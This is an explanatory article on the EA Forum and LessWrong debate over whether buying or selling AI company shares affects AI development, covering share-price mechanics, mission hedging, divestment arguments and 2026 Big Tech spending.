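# Does buying AI stocks speed up AI development? The debate on the EA Forum and LessWrong

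## The question and where it came from

Since about 2020, people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence have argued over whether buying shares in companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet helps those companies build AI faster. Most of the argument has taken place on the EA Forum and LessWrong, which have many readers in common. The EA Forum is the main discussion board of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. LessWrong is an older forum about reasoning, where Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have long written about the dangers of AI.

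Many of those readers fear that companies will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, before anyone knows how to control it, so they would like development to go more slowly. They also take the technology seriously enough to expect its makers to earn a great deal of money. That gives them a reason to buy AI-exposed stocks, which are shares in listed companies whose profits depend heavily on AI, but buying them feels like contributing to the thing they fear. In *Investing in light of AI risk*, a LessWrong user describes being sure that Nvidia's share price would soar and still not buying the stock.

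People who avoided AI stocks missed large gains. When *Investing for a world transformed by AI* appeared on LessWrong in 2023, an Nvidia share cost about $14.61, adjusted for a later share split. A commenter noted that it reached $147.63 on 8 November 2024, just over ten times as much.

The worry is older than that boom. After OpenAI unveiled its language model GPT-3 in 2020, a LessWrong user considered buying Microsoft and Alphabet stock, but hesitated. In a question whose title begins *What AI companies would be most likely to have a positive*, the user asked the forum which companies would leave the world better off if they got to AGI first. The user had only modest savings to invest, but reasoned that people who think alike tend to decide alike, so one small investor's choice represents the choices of many.

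### How a share purchase reaches a company

Halden, an invented chipmaker, has 100 million shares that trade at $10 each, so the market values it at $1 billion. Investors expect it to earn a steady $100 million a year, or $1 a share.

When someone buys 1,000 Halden shares through a broker, the $10,000 almost always goes to another investor, and Halden gets none of it. Existing shares like these trade on the secondary market. In the primary market, a company sells new shares or bonds and receives the money. The forum arguments are mostly about secondary-market purchases, which could help Halden only through its share price.

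Suppose Halden wants to raise $100 million for a new factory. At $10 a share, it must sell 10 million new shares. An owner with 1 million of the original 100 million shares would then have 1 million out of 110 million, so their stake would fall from 1% to about 0.91%, which is called dilution. At $12.50 a share, Halden needs to sell only 8 million new shares, and the same owner keeps about 0.93%.

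The share price can also determine whether the factory is worth building. A company's cost of capital is the return it must offer to those who lend to it or buy its shares. An investor who pays $10 for $1 of yearly earnings gets 10%, and one who pays $12.50 gets 8%. Suppose the factory would earn $9 million a year, a 9% return on its cost. If Halden pays for it with shares sold at $10, total earnings rise to $109 million but are split among 110 million shares. Each share then earns about 99 cents instead of a dollar, so the existing owners lose. If Halden sells the new shares at $12.50, the same earnings are split among only 108 million shares. Each earns about $1.01, so the existing owners gain.

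Many large companies buy more of their own shares than they sell. If Halden had $50 million to spare, it could buy and cancel 5 million of its own shares at $10 each (a buyback), but only 4 million at $12.50. A company that buys back more shares than it issues does not need a high share price to fund its factories, and a high price makes its buybacks more expensive.

Whether an ordinary purchase moves the price is a separate matter. Suppose that several large funds have studied Halden and put its value at $10 a share. An enthusiast with no information that the funds lack buys enough shares to push the price to $10.05. The shares now sell for five cents more than the funds think they are worth, so the funds sell until the price is back near $10. Price efficiency means that informed investors keep a share's price close to their estimate of its value, so uninformed trades barely move it. The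 enthusiast ends up with more shares and the funds with more cash, but Halden's position hasn't changed. How fully the funds correct the price depends on how much money they have and how much risk they will take to correct a small error.

### Four premises

"Buying AI stock speeds up AI" sounds like one claim. It needs four things to be true:

1. The purchase raises the share price.
2. The rise lasts long enough to matter to the company.
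3. A higher price gives the company more money, or more reason to spend.
4. The extra spending brings advanced AI sooner.

Each can fail without the others. The first fails if the funds in the Halden example sell to the enthusiast at exactly $10. The second fails if the price rises but falls back by Friday, and Halden next sells shares in the spring. The third depends on whether a company is funding-constrained, meaning it would spend more on AI if money were cheaper or easier to raise. If Halden already has the cash for every factory it wants, a higher share price changes little. The fourth fails if Halden spends the extra money on something other than AI, buys machines that a rival would otherwise have bought, or if progress is limited by something money can't easily buy. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Ethical AI investments?* suspected that Google was in roughly this position, already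 spending all it could use well and held back more by the difficulty of spotting talent and choosing research directions.

The premises are matters of degree, and their effects multiply. If a purchase moves the price a little, for a short time, at a company whose decisions depend a little on its share price, the claim is true, but the effect may still be too small to matter next to other considerations. Much of the forum dispute is about the size of the effect. Few participants say that it is exactly zero or that one person's retirement savings will change the date of AGI. Selling works the same way in reverse, so anyone who expects divestment (selling or refusing to hold a company's shares because of what it does) to slow AI down needs the same four premises.

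*Investing in light of AI risk* explicitly assumes that AI progress will keep depending heavily on computing power and infrastructure, and that slower progress is likely to be safer. The first assumption is part of premise four, though it is easy to miss. The second is not, because buying AI stocks could speed up AI even if faster progress were harmless. But without the second assumption, nobody on the forums would have had a reason to ask the question.

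Some people want to sell their AI stocks whether or not buying them speeds up AI development. The user who started the *Ethical AI investments?* thread had sold holdings in Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta without expecting the sale to change anything, and explained, "I don't want to invest in the end of humanity." That reason doesn't depend on any of the four premises.

### Mission hedging

An argument for owning shares in companies one opposes came from the study of charitable endowments, before most of these threads existed. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017), the economist Brigitte Roth Tran asked how much an endowment should invest in a firm whose activities run against the charity's mission, such as a tobacco company for a charity that fights smoking. A first version circulated at the University of California, San Diego, in 2015. The Federal Reserve issued the better-known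 version in April 2017, and *American Economic Review: Insights* published the article in 2019.

Endowments usually either sell such shares or ignore the problem and invest for profit. Roth Tran's model gives a reason to hold extra shares instead. If the firm's returns rise when it does more of what the charity opposes, the extra shares will give the charity more money when it has more to fight. Roth Tran named this "mission hedging". An ordinary investor spreads money across many firms to limit the effect of any one firm's luck. The hedging charity deliberately keeps some of that single-firm risk, because it needs more money when the firm does well.

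*A generalized strategy of 'mission hedging'* (Hauke Hillebrandt, 2018), a manuscript that also appeared on the EA Forum, brought the idea to effective altruists. Hillebrandt extended it from foundations to donors in general, and then to careers and political donations. In one example, a donor who thinks AI is a pressing danger buys shares in the big technology companies and gives the profits to organisations that guard against the risk.

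The manuscript's worked example is about climate change. A foundation has $1 million and faces two equally likely futures, mild warming and severe warming. It can hold a diversified portfolio, which earns $50,000 either way, or fossil fuel shares, which earn $10,000 if warming is mild (because the world burned less fuel) and $60,000 if it is severe. Climate charities do ten times as much good per dollar in the severe case. Hillebrandt measures the good in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year of life in full health.

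| | Mild warming | Severe warming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good done per $1,000 donated | 10 QALYs | 100 QALYs | |
| Ordinary portfolio: earnings | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Ordinary portfolio: good done | 500 QALYs | 5,000 QALYs | 2,750 QALYs |
| Fossil fuel shares: earnings | $10,000 | $60,000 | $35,000 |
| Fossil fuel shares: good done | 100 QALYs | 6,000 QALYs | 3,050 QALYs |

The hedger earns 30% less on average but does about 11% more good. The same reasoning applies to an AI donor, whose table would have "slow AI progress" and "fast AI progress" as column headings and technology shares in the last two rows.

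The figures are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on how much more good a donation does in the bad future. With the same earnings, the two strategies tie when a donation does four times as much good there, and below that the hedger does less good than the ordinary investor. So someone who wants to hedge against AI has to believe that a dollar spent on safety does several times as much good if AI is advancing fast as it would otherwise. That might be true if the danger is clearer by then and there is more to be done, but it may be false if governments and companies are already spending heavily on safety or there is too little time left for money to help. The EA Forum writer Michael Dickens later tested the strategy for AI and found that it usually did worse than a diversified portfolio with some borrowing.

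Hillebrandt saw that timing was a problem for the strategy. It might suit AI if progress is gradual, but the manuscript also cites the saying that "you cannot short the apocalypse," meaning that a bet that pays out during or after a disaster is of no use to a charity trying to prevent it. A hedge can also work for a while and then stop, if share prices keep rising after donations can no longer make a difference.

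The table also leaves out any harm caused by holding the shares. The hedger's whole advantage is 300 QALYs a year on $1 million, which $3,000 of donations would buy in the severe future. If owning the shares led the companies to do more than 300 QALYs' worth of extra damage, the foundation should have held the ordinary portfolio. Mission hedging therefore works only if the share price follows the company's activity and the hedger's own purchase has little or no effect on that activity, which means the four premises must be false, or nearly so, at the scale of that purchase.

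Hillebrandt said explicitly that the strategy will backfire unless markets are efficient. The argument that stock markets meet this condition is that other investors will buy what climate-minded investors sell. If climate-minded investors sell oil shares, the price dips and an investor without their concerns buys them, perhaps in exchange for shares in harmless companies. Each company still has the same capital as before. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued the opposite in a 2019 essay defending divestment. Hillebrandt did not extend the reassurance to every kind of investment. If someone provides seed money for a start-up with a new and harmful tobacco product, nobody else might have funded it, in which case the investor has caused harm. In the terms of the Halden example, that is a primary-market purchase.

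The manuscript's advice on what to buy makes the condition harder to dismiss. Hillebrandt preferred companies that cause the harm over companies that merely tend to do well when the harm is greater. By this reasoning, a global health charity should hold tobacco shares rather than medical device shares, because device sales can rise while people are healthy and fall while they are sick. For an AI donor, this favours the leading chipmakers and AI developers, the companies whose spending the donor would least like to increase.

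Hillebrandt also described a case in which hedgers could hurt an industry by buying into it. If a large group publicly promised to spend its investment gains on lobbying against whichever company led the industry, that company's success would help fund its opponents, so other investors would pay less for its shares. This would take a great deal of money, and Hillebrandt warned that the companies' own lobbying might far outweigh the group's.

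### The main threads

The discussions that matter most for what follows, in rough order:

- From 2018: readers of Hillebrandt's EA Forum post dispute whether donations go further as a problem grows, and whether the strategy suits AI at all.
- 2020: the LessWrong question beginning *What AI companies would be most likely to have a positive* draws the reply that Microsoft and Alphabet already have plenty of cash.
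- 2023, after Yudkowsky's February interview on the Bankless podcast: *Ethical AI investments?* on LessWrong, where a commenter tries to put a dollar figure on the effect of selling Microsoft shares.
- 2023, after 1 March: an EA Forum question on profiting from an AGI boom, beginning *Which stocks or ETFs should you invest in to take advantage*, where users discuss the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's advice against funding AI companies.
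- 6 November 2023: *How to (hopefully ethically) make money off of AGI* (2023), a LessWrong dialogue on building a portfolio that does well as AGI becomes a bigger deal.
- 2024: Benjamin Todd warns on the EA Forum that AI stocks could crash, and a commenter answers that AI safety donors should not own them in the first place.
- Later: *Investing in light of AI risk* on LessWrong, written when some of the big cloud companies were issuing bonds solely to build AI infrastructure.

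## How a higher share price could help a company build AI

Suppose that Halden's shares have risen from $10 to $12.50 and will stay there. The higher price could lead Halden to do more AI work in four ways. It makes money cheaper to raise, lets the company pay its staff with fewer shares, and makes other companies cheaper to buy. It may also persuade managers and investors that AI deserves more spending.

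### Raising money

At the higher price, Halden can fund its factory by selling fewer new shares, and loans may get cheaper too. Shareholders take the first losses when a company does badly, so lenders care how much the shareholders have at stake. A $100 million loan equals 10% of Halden's market value at the old price and 8% at the new one. A bank may accept a lower interest rate if it thinks the new price is justified, but not if it thinks investors have overvalued the company.

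Cheaper funding makes little difference to a company that already has all the money it can use. Zvi Mowshowitz, a former Jane Street Capital trader, based a rule on this in March 2023. *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* answered the question of whether to invest in AI companies with "Not if the company could plausibly be funding constrained." It argued that, by default, investment gives an AI company more funding and more ambition, and so speeds up AI. It made exceptions for Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, because they had "essentially unlimited cash" and their share prices hardly affected their funding. It made no exception for Facebook and did not explain why. An EA Forum user who quoted the rule added that the whole tech sector had recently seemed shorter of cash, given its layoffs.

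In November 2023 Mowshowitz discussed the question again with Oliver Habryka, Will Eden and Noah Kreutter, in the LessWrong dialogue on making money from AGI. One participant accepted that buying a stock lowers the company's cost of capital, but thought only billionaires needed to worry about it. Eden called the link between buying existing shares and helping a company "very loose, not zero", and asked what a high price could do for a company that had sold no new shares since it first listed. Another participant said that Microsoft and Google had "infinite war chests" and would spend the same on AI whatever any reader bought, and that Nvidia was already expanding as fast as its production allowed. The same participant had ethical concerns about investing in private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where an investor might change the cost of capital.

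By 2026 the war chests were no longer infinite. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft put more than $210 billion into capital spending (long-lasting assets such as data centres and servers) in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. Free cash flow is the money left from a company's operations after capital spending. For the four together, it fell from $209 billion to $62 billion a year. Fitzgerald also tracked how their plans for 2026 grew:

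| | 2026 plan, as of January | 2026 plan, as of October | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | Negative |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | Negative |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | Negative |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion | Positive |

Not all of this spending is for AI, but Alphabet told investors that the vast majority of its third-quarter total went on technical infrastructure to support its AI work. *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confidence* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the research firm GlobalData counts Oracle, too, among the five giants committing enormous sums to data centres and chips.

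On 1 June 2026, Alphabet (2026) announced that it would sell $80 billion of shares and securities that later convert into shares, to expand its AI computing capacity. Two days later it raised the total to $84.75 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Alphabet Increases Record-Breaking Stock Offering to Feed AI Demand* (2026). Dina (2026), in *Alphabet raises record $85B in equity for AI infrastructure*, calls it the largest stock offering ever. This was a primary-market sale, so the money went to the company. Alphabet had also borrowed more than $85 billion over the previous year. Its operations had brought in $174 billion in the year to March, a little less than it then planned to invest in 2026.

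In that sale, Berkshire Hathaway, the investment company, agreed to buy $5 billion of one class of Alphabet stock at $351.81 a share, or about 14.2 million shares. If the price had been 10% higher, Alphabet would have issued only about 12.9 million shares for the same $5 billion, diluting its other owners less. About $30 billion of the original $80 billion was to cover tax on staff shares, so Morningstar's *Alphabet raises $80 billion for AI efforts* treats only $50 billion as relevant to investors. A 10% change in the share price would change the amount raised from the same number of shares by about $5 billion. That is around 2.5% of Alphabet's capital spending plan for the year, and Alphabet could probably have borrowed the difference.

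Mowshowitz's exemption is partly wrong, because these companies do not have unlimited cash and at least one of them has sold shares to pay for AI. His claim that their funding changes little with the share price has held up better. A company that uses outside money is not funding-constrained if it could raise the same amount on slightly worse terms and would still want to spend it. Amazon's management told analysts, "We can fund this plan." Microsoft trimmed its 2026 figure by $5 billion and blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) contrasts Microsoft, which was still generating plenty of cash, with rivals that rising costs had pushed towards the capital markets.

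Meta looks closer to a limit. Tomer Padova (2026) reported in the Israeli newspaper *Globes* that at the end of October the rating agency S&P turned its outlook on Meta's credit negative and forecast a $71 billion cash shortfall for 2027. Smaller companies are even more exposed. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reports that shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 12% on 5 November 2026, and that the cost of insuring its debt against default reached a record. Mowshowitz's rule can still be used to sort companies, but fewer of them now pass. It applies most directly when an AI company first lists on the stock market and sells new shares.

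### Paying staff in shares

A higher share price can still help the companies Eden asked about, which never sell new shares, because they give shares to their employees. One participant in the dialogue said that most big tech companies issue new shares this way every year, and that at many of them these shares amount to several per cent of the company. Another said that share pay was about 50% of salaries at most tech companies, and reasoned that a higher price therefore gives a company more capital fairly directly.

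Suppose Halden employs 200 engineers and pays each $200,000 in cash and $100,000 in shares a year. At $10 a share, each engineer gets 10,000 shares, so Halden issues 2 million, or 2% of the company. When the price rises to $12.50, the result depends on the wording of Halden's contracts.

If the contracts promise $100,000 worth of shares, each engineer now gets 8,000 shares. The engineers are no better off, and recruiting is no easier for Halden. But Halden issues 400,000 fewer shares to them, and it could sell that many to investors for $5 million without diluting its owners any more than before.

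If the contracts promise 10,000 shares, each engineer's grant is now worth $125,000. Halden could offer recruits $25,000 less in cash and still match the old package, which would save $5 million a year across 200 engineers. Or it could keep salaries the same and outbid its rivals.

The gain is $5 million either way, because it is the 2 million shares Halden hands out multiplied by the $2.50 rise in price. Engineers who received shares before the rise also gain, and those who must stay a few more years to collect their shares have more reason to do so. All of this depends on the engineers expecting the price to hold. If they expect it to fall back before they can sell, they will value 10,000 shares at less than $125,000 and ask for more cash.

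The "infinite war chests" speaker also replied to this, saying that companies adjust their grants to the share price and that the richest ones hire as if they had unlimited money, held back only by social limits on pay. The first point describes the dollar-value contract, under which a higher share price lets a company grant fewer shares but doesn't help it recruit. The second point holds up less well now, for the reasons in the table above. The claim that share pay translates directly into capital is also dated, because it assumed that salaries were most of a tech company's expenses. Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026 is about 45% of a year's revenue at its first-quarter rate.

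Alphabet set aside $30 billion for taxes on staff shares, but a higher share price would not free any of that money for data centres. When employees receive their shares, Alphabet pays the tax in cash and sells new shares to replace that cash. If the share price doubled, both the tax on a given number of staff shares and the proceeds from each new share would double, so Alphabet would still have to sell the same number of new shares to cover the tax.

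### Buying other companies

A company can also pay for an acquisition with its own shares. Say Halden wants to buy Merrow, an invented start-up with a good team of chip designers. Merrow's owners want $50 million. If Halden's share price is $10, it must hand over 5 million shares. At $12.50, it needs only 4 million, or it could still offer 5 million, now worth $62.5 million, and beat a rival bidder who stops at $55 million.

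Enthusiasm for AI rarely lifts only one company, though. Merrow designs AI chips too, so its owners will probably ask for more:

| Rise in Merrow's value | Merrow's price | Halden shares needed at $12.50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | 4 million |
| 12.5% | $56.25 million | 4.5 million |
| 25% | $62.5 million | 5 million |
| 50% | $75 million | 6 million |

The cost of the purchase to Halden depends on its value relative to Merrow's. If both companies rise by 25%, Halden gains no advantage, and if Merrow rises faster, the boom makes the purchase more expensive. Someone who buys a fund of AI stocks pushes up possible acquirers and listed targets together, which gives the acquirers little or no advantage. Merrow's owners may also suspect that Halden's shares are overpriced and insist on cash.

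Even a cheap acquisition does not obviously speed up AI, because the designers were already designing chips before it. With Halden's factories and money behind them, they might get more done, or less. Eden expected public companies to buy some of the booming private ones. That prospect may have a stronger effect than the acquisitions themselves, because investors have more reason to fund start-ups when they expect them to sell for high prices.

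### When the company is buying its own shares

Each gain so far comes from handing out shares at a higher price. A company that buys back its own shares is on the other side of that trade. For the owners who keep their shares, roughly:

*gain = (shares issued − shares bought back) × rise in price*

Suppose Halden gives its staff 2 million shares this year and buys back 5 million. If the price rises by $2.50, Halden gains $5 million on the staff shares but pays $12.5 million more for the buyback, leaving its remaining owners $7.5 million worse off. Similarly, if Halden buys Merrow with 5 million new shares and then buys back 5 million to undo the dilution, it has in effect paid cash and gained nothing from its high share price.

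That shows who gains and loses money, but AI spending may not change to match. Halden's directors might decide that their shares are poor value at $12.50, cancel the buyback and put the cash into the factory. The high price would then lead to more building, even though it made buybacks more expensive. Or the directors might go ahead with the buyback and have less left for everything else. A large share sale like Alphabet's makes it more likely that a high price helps on balance, but the effect on any company depends on how many shares it buys back in the same period.

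### Market signals

A share price might change what a company builds even if the company never issues another share, because managers can learn from the price and profit when it rises. If Halden's shares jump whenever it announces a new AI chip, its directors may conclude that investors know something about future demand. Its chief executive, who owns shares, also gets richer.

*Socially Responsible Divestment* (Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier, 2022) uses a mathematical model to study how an investor can reward a harmful firm for reducing its harm. The firm wants to raise money to expand, and its manager can take a step that reduces the harm but lowers the firm's value. A large investor who cares about both profit and harm announces a trading strategy in advance. If the investor refuses to hold any shares, more cautious investors must hold them all, and they will do so only at a lower price,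 so the firm raises less money and grows less. If the investor instead promises to buy shares once the manager takes the step, the price rises as a reward. The firm then grows more but does less harm for its size. The promise works better than the refusal when the step is effective enough at reducing harm.

Buying shares rewards a manager only if the purchase depends on what the manager does. In the model, total refusal gives the manager no incentive to improve, because the investor stays away regardless. By the same logic, someone who buys an AI stock and holds it through everything doesn't reward any particular decision, but a crowd that buys whenever a company announces bigger data centres rewards bigger data centres. Edmans and colleagues also add a trader who cares only about profit and buys half of the shares that the large investor leaves. This trader weakens both strategies, but weakens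 refusal more than the promise.

Managers may not gain much from a high share price anyway. Davies and Van Wesep (2015), in *The Unintended Consequences of Divestment*, point out that companies typically give chief executives either a set dollar value of shares or options to buy shares at the price on the day of the grant. Halden's chief executive might get $1 million of shares a year. If Halden's shares return 10% a year at the old price and 8% at the new one, that grant would earn $100,000 a year before the rise and $80,000 after it. The higher price helps with shares the executive already owns and is about to sell, but it makes each new grant less rewarding. Davies and Van Wesep concluded that a successful divestment campaign, by lowering the price and raising later returns, could reward executives for continuing what the campaigners oppose. They accept that pay tied to the share price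 in the near future could change this, and they leave aside the effect on the cost of capital.

Benjamin Todd's May 2024 warning about an AI crash was mainly about money, and partly about what a crash would signal. Todd expected a crash to lengthen AI timelines modestly by reducing investment capital. For example, start-ups with no revenue might fail to raise venture funding and close. Todd guessed that a 50% fall in AI stocks might push back their estimate of when transformative AI would arrive by a couple of years. Not all of that delay would be caused by the crash, because a crash would also be evidence that AI was catching on more slowly than investors had hoped. Todd did not say how much of the delay came from each.

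Autumn 2026 provided a partial test. *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom* (Kobie, 2026) reported that data-centre and cloud companies' shares fell in October after the bank Barclays downgraded major providers. *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* (Kitson, 2026) reported that investors sold big technology shares at the end of the month, after a week of results in which Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon signalled that they would keep spending. Reuters reported that Nvidia's shares fell 9% on 5 November and those of its rival AMD fell 15%.

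In late October, then, investors were signaling fairly clearly that companies should spend less, but the biggest spenders mostly ignored them. Amazon said it would invest "meaningfully more" in 2027, Alphabet expected a significant increase, and Meta raised the bottom of its range for 2026. Only Microsoft lowered its figure, by about 3%, which it attributed to the late deliveries. Thoelcke (2026) reported in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* that by 12 November analysts were trimming their forecasts of AI spending, while companies that rent out chips said customers were lined up for years.

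That is evidence against a strong, quick effect at the largest companies, but they had set out those plans before the fall of 5 November, and data centre plans take more than a few weeks to change. These companies are also the least likely to show the effect Todd described, which was about start-ups with no revenue.

Later cuts would be hard to interpret too. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, linked the November fall to elections two days earlier in which voters had rejected data centres. UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction could threaten about 30% of the data-centre capacity the US was expected to add in 2028. If companies do build less that year, local opposition could explain both the cuts and the fall in share prices.

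## Whether one investor can move the price

In *Analyzing divestment*, Christiano (2019) argued that selling shares in a harmful company can be a cheap way to shrink it. The first dollar sold has the largest effect relative to its cost, and an investor might "sacrifice <$1 to reduce EvilCo's output by >$5". If that is right, buying shares helps the company grow in the same way, so mission hedgers would add to the harm they are hedging against.

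The low cost follows from ordinary portfolio theory. Suppose an investor chooses to hold $10,000 of Halden shares. Each extra dollar in Halden adds some expected profit, but it also puts more of the investor's savings in one company. The investor stopped at $10,000 because the extra profit at that point only just made up for the extra risk, so giving up the last dollar costs almost nothing. Suppose the first dollar earns 4 cents a year after an allowance for risk, and this return falls steadily to zero for the last dollar. Selling $100 of the shares then costs the investor 2 cents a year, while selling all of them costs $200 a year.

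The effect on Halden doesn't start near zero in the same way. Someone else has to hold the shares, and the more Halden stock people own, the less they want another share. One LessWrong commenter imagined 25 investors with four shares each. If one of them sells all four, the others must take a fifth share, which is worth less to them than their fourth. The price falls slightly, the company's cost of capital rises, and it builds a little less. Selling twice as much should have about twice the effect. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each dollar sold cuts Halden's output by 10 cents a year:

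| Shares sold | Yearly cost to the investor | Yearly cut in output | Cut per dollar given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0.02 | $10 | $500 |
| $1,000 | $2 | $100 | $50 |
| $10,000 | $200 | $1,000 | $5 |

Christiano concluded that many people should own less of the companies they think harmful, and that specialised funds could make this easier by betting against those companies while holding others. The weak point in his argument is the figure of 10 cents in lost output for each dollar of shares sold. If the loss were only a hundredth of a cent, selling $100 of shares would cost the investor twice as much as it took from Halden.

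Hillebrandt argued on the EA Forum that divestment doesn't move share prices much, and that even if it did, companies with plenty of cash would hardly notice. Hillebrandt accepted that the first dollar of divestment is free, but pointed out that later dollars are not, and that divestment funds would be hard to set up and would appeal to few people, so the total benefit would be small.

The fourth objection was that the money would do more good elsewhere. The fossil fuel industry sells about $10 trillion a year, so even if each dollar sacrificed cut output by $10, ending those sales would cost $1 trillion. Hillebrandt thought clean energy research would be a better use of that money. Hillebrandt also doubted that a dollar could have that much effect, because companies could then ruin their competitors by betting against their shares.

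An EA Forum user replied that Christiano was more convincing on the first two points and Hillebrandt on the last two. The user added that the third might not apply to AI, because there was no AI divestment movement to scale up and the tech giants were huge compared with anything these donors could invest. The fourth needed new numbers, and the user estimated that cutting the largest tech companies' output by 1% would cost around $10 billion if each dollar of cost reduced output by $10. That implies output of $10 trillion a year, several times what those companies sell, so the real cost should be lower. But the user also doubted that a 1% cut would do any good.

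### Target prices

A user in the 2023 EA Forum thread on profiting from an AGI boom defended Hillebrandt's first objection more fully. The user said that fund managers dominate the market and, like the funds in the Halden example, trade against any move away from their own target price. Because these managers together control trillions of dollars, the user thought that their valuations set the price and that ordinary supply and demand did not apply. Index funds, which buy shares without judging their value, might have weakened this effect, but that took tens of trillions of dollars, far more than even the largest charity has.

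A commenter on the LessWrong thread *Should I Divest from AI* attributed a similar argument to the economist James Miller: if divestment lowers a share price, people looking for a profit can buy until the price recovers. The user who started the thread found this counterintuitive. Microsoft, Google and Nvidia made up more than 10% of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, so LessWrong readers with index funds probably owned millions of dollars' worth of AI stocks together.

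In the EA Forum thread, another user replied that small investors do move some prices. Small investors owned over 40% of Tesla, compared with less than 25% of Microsoft and around 30% of Nvidia and Google. Some funds also follow price trends instead of targets. Other funds might treat enthusiasm among small investors as a sign of future sales, especially at a company like Tesla that sells to the public, so small investors' buying could raise those funds' targets. The user still expected effective altruists' effect on AI companies to be negligible and saw no reason for them to avoid investing.

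Funds that trade on target prices can't keep a share's price completely fixed, because they dislike risk too. A fund that values Halden at $10 won't put all its money into Halden at $9.99, since its estimate might be wrong. It will buy a little at $9.99 and more at $9.50. Christiano's argument therefore holds in principle, and its practical importance depends on how small a discount is enough to attract the funds.

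### Evidence on one share and on the whole market

The discount from a whole divestment movement appears to be tiny. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) calculates how much divestment raises the cost of capital of the companies it targets. The result depends on the fraction of money that avoids those companies, the fraction of the market they make up, and how closely their shares move with the rest. Socially conscious investors held less than 2% of US stock market wealth and avoided about a quarter of companies. The avoided shares rose and fell almost in step with the others, so other investors could swap one kind for the other with little extra risk.

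The result was a rise of 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 of a percentage point. At Halden, that would lower the share price from $10 to about $9.996. The authors estimated that investors holding over 80% of the market would have to divest to have a significant effect. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies* gives an earlier version of the estimate, which was 0.35 basis points, or 8 using a trade group's much larger count of ethically invested money. Even 8 basis points would lower Halden's share price by only about 8 cents.

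These figures are for a large group of companies and many investors acting together. Berk and van Binsbergen also looked at individual shares, using the index that the largest social index fund follows. When a company entered or left the index because its ethical rating changed, its share price barely moved.

A share's price does move when funds much larger than any one investor have to buy it. In a 2019 talk, John Halstead, then head of applied research at the charity Founders Pledge, said that index funds must buy a company's shares when it joins the S&P 500, even though its business has not improved. The purchases still affect the price three months later, but probably not after about six. Halstead doubted that divestment would need 80% of the market to affect prices, because traders can't move freely between markets. He thought the tipping point might come when the money avoiding an industry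 was about as large as the industry itself.

*In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2021) found a much larger effect for the stock market as a whole. Gabaix and Koijen measured how prices responded when large investors' demand changed for reasons unrelated to news about the market. Each dollar that moved into shares raised the total value of the market by about $5.

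They attribute this to the rules that funds follow. A $100 million fund that must keep 80% of its money in shares and the rest in bonds holds $80 million of shares. If share prices rise by 1%, its shares are worth $80.8 million and the whole fund is worth $100.8 million. It may hold only 80% of that, or $80.64 million, in shares, so it sells $160,000 of them, or 0.2%. If every fund worked this way, newcomers who wanted to buy 0.2% of the market would have to push prices up by 1%, five times as much.

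Selling Apple shares to buy Nvidia adds no money to the stock market. The 80% fund can also sell Nvidia when it looks expensive and buy another chipmaker, so buying one company's shares should have a smaller effect per dollar than buying the whole market. Someone who moves savings from a bank account into AI stocks both adds money to the stock market and shifts demand towards AI companies. The added market value is a paper gain for shareholders, which the companies can't spend.

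A public campaign may lower the funds' target prices, which someone who quietly sells Nvidia shares cannot do. In *Voice Through Divestment*, Becht, Pajuste and Toniolo found that high-carbon companies' share prices fell when pledges to sell fossil fuel shares went viral. They argue that the pledges stigmatised the industry and made investors more worried that its assets would lose their value.

### The Microsoft estimate

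One commenter in *Ethical AI investments?* tried to estimate a single investor's effect on the price. They had first suggested rounding it to zero, because an ordinary sale probably wouldn't lower the price by even a cent. Another user objected that a small chance of an effect doesn't imply a small expected effect. If only one sale in a hundred lowers the price by a cent, each sale lowers it by a hundredth of a cent on average. If large investors affect the price, small ones can't all have exactly zero effect, since a fund could sell $300 million of shares in a thousand small batches.

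The commenter replied that the expected effect was negligible too, and worked through an example in which someone sells $300,000 of Microsoft shares, then about 1,000 shares:

1. The sale lowers the price by one cent for one month. The commenter thought both figures were probably big overestimates.
2. Microsoft can borrow at 2% a year. If its share price fell from $300 to $100, it would have to pay 4%. A fall of $200 therefore adds two percentage points, and a fall of one cent adds 0.0001 of a point.
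3. Microsoft has about $60 billion of debt, so a price one cent lower for a year would cost it $60,000 in interest. One month costs $5,000.
4. Microsoft spends about $50 billion a year, including perhaps $5 billion on AI. If the loss falls evenly on everything it does, AI loses 10% of the $5,000, or $500.

The commenter ignored the effect on new shares because Microsoft was buying back more than it issued. They also admitted the margin of error was larger than their estimate.

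Their upper limit, which relied on fewer guesses, was that a $1,000 purchase can't make Microsoft more than $1,000 richer. If it could, Microsoft would buy its own shares until the advantage disappeared. Another user reached the same limit by arguing that the most a buyer can do is get Microsoft to sell them a new share, which gives the company one dollar for each dollar spent. This limits how much money Microsoft gains, but not quite how much it spends, because it might borrow more against the new money.

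The same user questioned the last step of the calculation. Microsoft might spend only 10% of its budget on AI but put most of any *extra* dollar into it, which would raise the $500 estimate to close to $5,000. This objection is stronger now that Microsoft is spending much more on data centres.

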